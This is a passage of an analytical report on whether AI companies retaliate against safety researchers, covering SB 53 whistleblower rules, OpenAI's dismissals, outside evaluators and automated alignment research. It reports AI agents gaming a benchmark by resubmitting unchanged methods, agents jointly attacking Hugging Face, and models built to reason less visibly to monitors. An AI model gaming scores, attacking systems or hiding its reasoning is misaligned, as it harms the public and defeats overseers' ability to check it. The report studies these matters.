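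A reorganisation could still be a pretext for retaliation. A manager who wants to silence one person in a team of seven can move all seven to make the decision look neutral. Evidence from inside the company would help to distinguish a pretext from a genuine reorganisation. Retaliation would be more likely if managers planned the change only after an objection, gave the critics worse posts than their colleagues, or stopped the disputed work while continuing the rest. It would be less likely if the same people kept their chips and their access to executives under a new manager.

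### What it costs to lose safety staff

How much a company needs to keep its safety staff depends on how many other people can do their work, what the company loses if nobody does it, and whether anyone outside the company requires it. Few people seem able to lead this work. OpenAI went to a rival to fill its Preparedness post, although Altman's praise for the person he had just hired is not an independent assessment. Many more people can probably do narrower research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) recruited 28 people who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on a relevant problem. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field, and the study paid them $150 an hour.

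If 2.5 years' work makes someone an experienced safety researcher, the supply can grow much faster than that of hospital consultants, though this figure doesn't show how many such researchers there are now. A company may therefore be able to replace a junior member of its safety staff fairly quickly, but the person who set the team's research agenda will be harder to replace.

The invented example below keeps scarcity constant and changes only the consequences of a vacancy. Each post takes two months to fill. The product will earn $50 million a month once launched. Launching it without a safety test raises the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 3%. An accident would cost $2 billion, of which the company would pay a quarter and the public the rest.

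| Vacant post | Meanwhile | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---:|
| Capability researcher | Launch waits two months | $100 million |
| Safety researcher, test optional | Launch goes ahead without the test | $5 million |
| Safety researcher, test compulsory | Launch waits two months | $100 million |

The $5 million is the extra 1% chance of an accident multiplied by the company's $500 million share of the damage. The public bears another $15 million in expected harm, but that doesn't increase the researcher's bargaining power. The company may not notice even its own expected loss, because 97 out of 100 such launches would go well without the test. Everyone notices a missed launch date, which is one reason AI companies compete so hard for capability researchers.

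Safety work can also have commercial value. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told Tang that Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. A company that markets itself as careful loses more when its best-known safety researcher resigns in protest, at least if customers hear about it. But it could keep that reputation for a while after cutting less visible work, since customers rarely know which tests its staff skipped.

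For most of the period in which OpenAI closed its safety teams, American law did not require the work they did. Obsolete noted that developers operated under voluntary commitments they could break without real consequences. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. OpenAI rejected the implication that it had become less rigorous. It also published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but criticised the company for dropping a promise to test versions of its models trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

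California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risks, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

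The law requires this work, so it probably makes safety staff somewhat harder to do without, but the effect may be small. Companies write their own protocols and can revise them if they publish a justification. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, far less than the $100 million that a two-month delay costs in the example. Companies can also still reorganise their safety staff, provided the required work gets done.

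### Automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Chen and colleagues, working at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could do some of it. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small AI model and wrote the code. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw one another's results and could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

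The researchers measured each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark, or standard test:

share closed = (score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. It falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one and ignoring the others. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

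The 28 human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. At the stated price of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost $128 for that time, while one researcher working the full eight hours allowed cost $1,200. The $128 excludes the chips used for training and the work of choosing and checking the benchmarks. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

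Chen and colleagues did not consider the comparison fair. The humans had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it. The strongest researchers at AI companies might also have done better than the people in the study, given more time and a stronger incentive. Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

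In a smaller experiment that was closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering only the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training.

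The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed a human team at getting a strong model to learn from a weaker teacher. But the results "vanished in production", according to the article's full headline.

These experiments suggest that AI may soon make it easier to replace staff who find fixes for known, measurable problems. Staff who discover new problems are harder to replace this way, because an agent cannot improve a score on a benchmark that nobody has built. Chen and colleagues also pointed out that some failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. They proposed that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

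Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the greater danger lies in work that is hard to check. Much alignment research involves judgements that can't be clearly scored, and automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents detect. A company would then believe its model was safe when it was not. The paper does not consider deliberate sabotage, so its argument applies even if the agents are trying to help.

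Whether managers retaliate against a researcher depends on how hard they think the researcher is to replace. If they wrongly believe that AI agents have taken over the researcher's work, they will feel free to move or dismiss the researcher, and the error may stay hidden until something goes wrong. The company will also have fewer employees who know enough about the risks to object. Managers who take this problem seriously might instead pay more for the few people who can judge whether the agents' work is sound.

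### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could make safety staff more valuable, because someone inside the company has to supply the evidence and explain gaps in it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. The arrangement excluded the designs of Anthropic's models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings it could share.

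Evaluators can also compete with employees, since a company that has a nonprofit run its tests may decide it needs fewer testers of its own. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the outsiders can see and publish. A company that controls both can end an inconvenient arrangement more easily than it could ignore a regulator. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reported that the final version of SB 53 no longer mentioned third-party audits, which would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans.

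### Who SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives safety staff more legal protection than their colleagues, though it also protects others. Its whistleblower section creates a special category of "covered employee", which the text published by FindLaw defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury caused by loss of control of a model, and some thefts of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

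Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees may report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, under California's general whistleblower statute. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes the same two levels of protection. For example, any employee may report that a company has published a false account of its safety measures, but only a covered employee has clear protection for reporting that a lawful project could kill many people.

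| What the employee reports | Covered employee | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| The company is violating SB 53 | Protected | Protected |
| A catastrophic danger, with no law broken | Protected | Not clearly protected |

The law therefore gives the most protection to safety staff, who have relatively little market power. A capability researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would have had to show that his duties included managing the risk of critical incidents. LawAI thought the courts might read the definition of a covered employee broadly enough to include anyone responsible for information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. The law generally does not cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models.

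Under the earliest drafts, any employee, contractor, board member or officer could have qualified, but amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared that wider protection would expose trade secrets and invite unfair accusations. LawAI said one advantage of the narrower rule is that the people it covers are likely to make better-informed reports.

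The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. The risk must be foreseeable, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious acts by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a system that escapes control. The section expressly covers danger from a catastrophic risk, so a covered employee does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt. San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far when it classed the law as offering no protection before harm occurs.

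A report must also go to a recipient listed in the section. The text on FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem, but not journalists or the general public. A researcher who posts a warning online, as Coxon did, cannot rely on this section, even if the warning is accurate.

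Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel that covered employees can use if they act in good faith. The section protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. LawAI pointed out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under the section. This matters most for scarce experts, who are easier to identify.

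If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. This helps an employee whose record suddenly worsens after a report, but less so in a reorganisation, because the company can point to the colleagues who had not criticised it and were moved at the same time.

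The labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large AI company. An employee who sues can ask the court to halt the retaliation and can recover legal fees. LawAI expected that employees could also recover damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticised the statute for omitting compensatory and punitive damages and predicted further litigation over what employees could recover. That uncertainty matters much more than the size of the fine to a researcher with millions of dollars in unvested equity.

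New York's AI safety law differs by relying on the state's existing protections for whistleblowers. According to San Francisco Public Press, these cover employees who reasonably believe that something poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI noted that New York also protects contractors, and that a danger to just one person is enough.

The wider protection in California's SB 53 depends on an employee's duties, which the employer can change. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning, and Candela chose to work on healthcare. If SB 53 had been in force, either might have stopped being a covered employee when he changed roles. He could still have reported a violation of the law, but he would not have had clear protection for warning the authorities about a lawful project that he considered catastrophically dangerous.

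## OpenAI's dismissals of researchers in 2024 and 2026, and critics who kept their jobs

Most of OpenAI's safety staff kept their jobs when the company closed their teams. But OpenAI dismissed at least five researchers who worked on safety or had recently done so, two in April 2024 and three in the autumn of 2026. The stated reason both times was mishandling confidential information, which was also part of Google's case against Margaret Mitchell. At least four of the five OpenAI researchers have publicly disputed the stated reason.

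### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cited a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Izmailov had moved from Superalignment to research on AI reasoning, so working on the models' capabilities did not protect him from dismissal.

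Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo about protecting OpenAI's model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. According to *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources staff then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

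OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing him was a different document, a brainstorming paper he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. But he said the company also told him that the security memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning", according to *openai 8 the right to warn*, a copy of the same blog post. Before dismissing him, OpenAI had questioned him about his views on safety, the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company, and his actions during the board crisis of November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

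These details all come from Aschenbrenner. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If his account is accurate, he may have both broken a rule and suffered retaliation, because without the memo the company would only have warned him about the shared document. Sending the memo to the board was not a leak in any ordinary sense, since the directors oversaw the company.

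NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that other employees had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, which suggests that the warnings had some merit. If many people gave the same warning and kept their jobs, the warning alone would not explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but nobody has published a record of what happened to the others.

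Aschenbrenner's career recovered quickly. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting rapid progress in AI. He then founded an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Because he did not need a job at another AI laboratory, a reputation for leaking would have harmed him less than a researcher who needs access to the largest models.

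### Three researchers who wanted AI to stay readable

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on OpenAI teams that dealt with AI safety and with making the company's models follow human intentions, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni and Korbak were already known in the field when they joined. In 2025 they had co-led a paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. People can read it to see how a model reaches a decision and to catch misbehaviour, so the paper called on developers to preserve it. Wang co-wrote the paper, as did leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. She later coined the word "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up.

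Few people in this kind of research had the standing of these three. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, called the 2025 paper "extremely influential". But OpenAI did not need them to keep its products running, and experts in reading models are less useful to a company that wants to build a less readable model.

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer but write down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a piece asking companies not to develop such models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Balesni posted a link to the draft in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni said OpenAI had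 authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

Korbak disagreed with the company about how much access outside investigators should get. After hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face in July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him its main technical contact, while METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the records.

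The investigators had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they first had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

The three were open about their opinions. Balesni wrote on social media that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

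### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also said he worried about companies racing to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security investigators questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and other employees. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

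About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

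| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier |

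Balesni and Korbak also said OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Wang said she had needed access to the executive's inbox for an earlier task. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share it. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something else she did with the inbox. The company has not publicly explained any such objection.

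No one disputes that the company checked the phones, that Korbak talked to Greenblatt on Signal, or that Wang opened an email not meant for her. The central allegation is that the three mishandled sensitive information. They say they never passed confidential information to outsiders and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI's public statements do not identify the information either.

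### The letter and OpenAI's response

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field, set clear rules for working with outside organisations, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

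OpenAI replied to the recommendations before the letter became public. In an internal memo on 7 October, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with them and did not dismiss employees for raising concerns. Two days later the company publicly defended the dismissals, saying a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

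OpenAI could agree with all three recommendations and still have retaliated. A promise to support open discussion is easy to keep until someone says something the company dislikes. But the company may have legal or ethical reasons for not publishing its evidence, as thezvi acknowledged. An employer that describes an employee's alleged misconduct in detail may expose itself to a lawsuit or reveal the secret it wants to protect.

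Thezvi also suggested that Aschenbrenner's case might have affected how much OpenAI told the researchers in 2026. Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly why it fired him, and his account made OpenAI look worse. An employer is safer giving the next dissenter only a vague reason, whether or not the real reason is a good one, but this makes it harder for anyone to check whether the stated reason is a pretext.

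The dispute did not lead to a staff revolt like that of November 2023. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October and published an essay saying that the company's culture was broken, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). His resignation may have been unrelated to the dismissals.

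OpenAI was still recruiting safety experts. Later in October, Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, who had left the company in May 2026, announced that he was returning to work on safety with Pachocki. Altman praised his skills and said that OpenAI had asked Mądry to take on the work. The company still valued knowledge of AI safety, but it seems to have wanted it from someone it trusted, so scarce expertise is weak protection for a specialist whose dispute with an employer is about trust.

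The three probably lost a lot of equity. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after starting work on their 2025 paper, so they had been there for less than 21 months when OpenAI dismissed them. If their original grants vested evenly over the usual four years, more than half of each was still unvested. As of late November 2026, none of the three seems to have sued the company or announced a new job.

California sued OpenAI that month over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The state sued under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than employment law. A win for California would support the researchers' concerns about monitoring, but it would not show why OpenAI dismissed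 them.

### New terms for outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last three all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access would not be comparable to that.

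The terms for Apollo's assessors affect how employees can raise concerns. The assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI approves. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before going further, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They have no access to Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

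Apollo's terms, quoted in Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what it can publish. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

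Clearer terms could protect a cautious employee. An approved researcher who answers an assessor's questions has a better defence than Korbak had for his chats on Signal. But a researcher who wants to report something managers have hidden may not be on the approved list. The assessor would have to tell OpenAI about the contact, so the researcher would lose the anonymity that might have made it safe to speak.

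Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its full, unredacted findings and can take disagreements about access directly to the committee, without going through the managers it is assessing. This does not help employees who are afraid to talk to Transluce, but it makes it harder for managers to hide what the assessors find.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI was quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". Balesni said that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. Neither is a neutral judge of OpenAI, but the November terms show that the disagreement over access was real. The dismissals removed two of the employees who had argued most persistently for more access.

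### Pretext, breach or a limit on information

The 2026 dismissals could have been retaliation under a pretext. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents. The company dismissed three prominent advocates of monitoring and slower development at the same hour, although it gave Wang a quite different reason than it gave the other two. It put nothing in writing and later played down the reason Wang says it gave her. These events are consistent with either an honest investigation or a search for grounds to dismiss three troublesome employees.

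If OpenAI was determined to silence the researchers, it is harder to explain why it had tolerated them for so long. Their views were public well before September, and Pachocki shared some of their worry about models that nobody could monitor. Dismissing them also drew far more attention to their criticism. Managers sometimes fail to foresee this, as Google may have with Timnit Gebru. OpenAI's managers may also have cared less about the researchers' opinions than about their efforts to let outsiders see more.

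OpenAI may instead have found a real breach. The investigation followed a news report about the design of an unreleased model, which is information a rival would want. Even Anthropic's more generous arrangement with METR excluded model designs. Investigators cannot check what someone sent in disappearing messages, so a company with valuable secrets could reasonably be suspicious of them. But using them does not prove a leak, because the messages may have been harmless.

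The breach could also have been less serious than a leak. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information outside established procedures. That might mean anything from opening an email by mistake or using an unapproved app to arrange a meeting to giving away the design of a new model. Dismissal would be easy to justify only if the breach was serious.

Another possibility is that OpenAI tolerates criticism from its employees but does not tolerate their sharing information outside its control. This fits Korbak's experience well, since he criticised the company freely and lost his job after an inquiry into his contacts with an outsider. It also fits Aschenbrenner's sharing of a document with outside researchers, but not the warning Aschenbrenner says he received for sharing his memo with OpenAI's own board.

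Freedom to express an opinion is worth less to a safety researcher than to most critics. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but a researcher inside the company is useful to the public because of what they have seen there, and nearly all of that is company information. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) took the dismissals as evidence that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A researcher who follows every confidentiality rule may be unable to give outsiders the evidence for a warning.

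Enforcing rules on information can also affect critics most, even when every breach is real. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 30% of every group use unapproved messaging apps for work. After a leak, investigators check the phones of only 20 people, all safety researchers. They would expect to find six real violations, while the other 294 people breaking the same rule would keep their jobs. If investigators chose those 20 because they often talked to outsiders, the company would mostly be punishing people for a normal part of safety work. If they chose them for criticising the company, the inquiry itself would be retaliation.

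As in Mitchell's case at Google, whether the dismissal looks like retaliation depends largely on how the company treated others who broke the same rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that the investigators also met other employees. If those employees had used Signal in the same way and received only a warning, the case for retaliation would be stronger, especially if they had not criticised the company. If they had objected as strongly as Korbak, broken no rules and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be more credible.

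On the public evidence, the best explanation for the 2026 dismissals is that OpenAI let researchers voice opinions but strictly forbade them to share company information. That would explain why it tolerated them for months and then suddenly dismissed them. But an employer can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it already wants to remove, as Aschenbrenner said OpenAI did to him. In the three later cases, nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether the researchers would only have been warned if they hadn't dissented.

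### Critics who kept their jobs

Many AI researchers have criticised their employers or the industry without losing their jobs. The largest known group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang said she was one of 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading AI companies.

The letter is a weak test of whether companies tolerate dissent. The signatories asked for government action to slow the whole industry, not for their own employer to give up a product while its rivals carried on. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of pacing in September, so punishing a signatory after that would have meant punishing support for the company's stated position. People who signed in July took some risk, because they could not be sure their leaders would agree.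 But they signed with more than a thousand others, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 had shown how hard it is to punish a large group.

Wang is a partial exception because she signed the letter and lost her job within about three months. OpenAI did not cite the letter as a reason, and if it had objected to the letter, it could have dismissed many other signatories. But Wang had been more prominent than most of them, so the others' continued employment does not rule out retaliation against her.

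At Anthropic, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with much of a departing colleague's warning. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic punished him, although outsiders would not see a lost project or a poor appraisal. Like the signatories, he expressed an opinion that did not rely on confidential information, and his chief executive also supported slower development. His case is consistent with Anthropic tolerating speech, but it does not show how the company would treat an employee who gave evidence to an outsider.

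In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly criticised the company for sending legal demands to nonprofits that had opposed it. He wrote that speaking out was "possibly a risk to my whole career". OpenAI did not dismiss him. Four months later it closed his team and made him chief futurist, and by August 2026 he had left.

Achiam's case could count as tolerance or as sidelining, depending on the period examined. A researcher who counted only dismissals in the month after his criticism would record no retaliation. One who looked at the whole next year would see that he lost his team and then left, but would have no evidence that either was connected to what he wrote. Achiam spoke positively about his new role when he took it, and the company was reorganising other teams at the time.

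Some of Balesni's colleagues may be a better comparison. He wrote the proposal on monitoring with others, and he shared Greenblatt's draft in a channel of about two dozen people. If his co-authors made the same arguments inside the company and kept their jobs, their position on monitoring was probably not enough to get someone fired. Their names and what happened to them are not public. Pachocki, who also criticised the race towards models that nobody can monitor, kept his job, but as chief scientist he helped set the company's policy.

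### The missing count of dissenters

A few dismissals cannot show how risky dissent is, because nobody knows how many people dissented and kept their jobs. The risk is the number of dismissed dissenters divided by the number of all dissenters, and the available figures show that the result depends heavily on which people are counted.

| Group | People | Known dismissals | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
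| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* at all companies | 1,386 | At least 1 | 0.07% |
| OpenAI staff who had not signed the letter for Altman by 20 November 2023 | 23 | At least 1 | 4% |
| Safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024 | 8 | 2 | 25% |

None of these percentages measures the risk of dismissal for dissent. The signatories mostly risked little, and the 0.07% counts only Wang because the public record does not show how many others later lost their jobs. Some of the 23 people who had not signed the letter for Altman may have been on leave, and others may have signed the next day. According to Transformer, at least four people who had apparently not signed left OpenAI within about six months: Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe. Of these four, only Aschenbrenner is known to have been fired.

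The 25% figure is the most misleading because it is the share of departures that were dismissals, two of eight, and leaves out every safety-minded employee who stayed. If another 72 people with the same concerns had stayed at OpenAI, the dismissal rate would have been two in 80, or 2.5%.

Researchers would also need to know how often companies dismiss people who have not dissented. The net effect of dissent is

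(dismissed dissenters ÷ all dissenters) − (other dismissed staff ÷ all other staff)

If AI companies dismissed 2% of employees every year for ordinary reasons, about 28 of the 1,386 signatories would lose their jobs within a year even if nobody retaliated. Reporters could easily find several of them and describe what looked like a campaign of retaliation. Conversely, if hundreds of employees left a company for ordinary reasons, it could also dismiss three critics for dissent without the total number of departures looking unusual.

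A fair comparison would also match people by what they did. Signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than pressing for outsiders to have more access to a company's models. Suppose only ten OpenAI employees, including Korbak and Balesni, had done what those two did, and the company dismissed both of them for it. The risk for those ten would be 20%, even if it were close to zero for the company's other critics. Scarce experts are more likely to belong to the smaller group, because managers assign them to sensitive investigations and outsiders want to hear from them.

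Fear can lower the share of objectors who are dismissed by discouraging employees from objecting. If 100 employees raise serious objections in one year and the company dismisses three of them, the rate is 3%. If the dismissals frighten most of the others, perhaps only ten people will object the following year, and the company may dismiss none of them, which would bring the rate to zero. Korbak's reports of frightened former colleagues suggest that this could happen at OpenAI, but the company had just fired Korbak. An anonymous survey of current staff, repeated over several years, would be better evidence, particularly if it also asked about objections they had decided not to raise.
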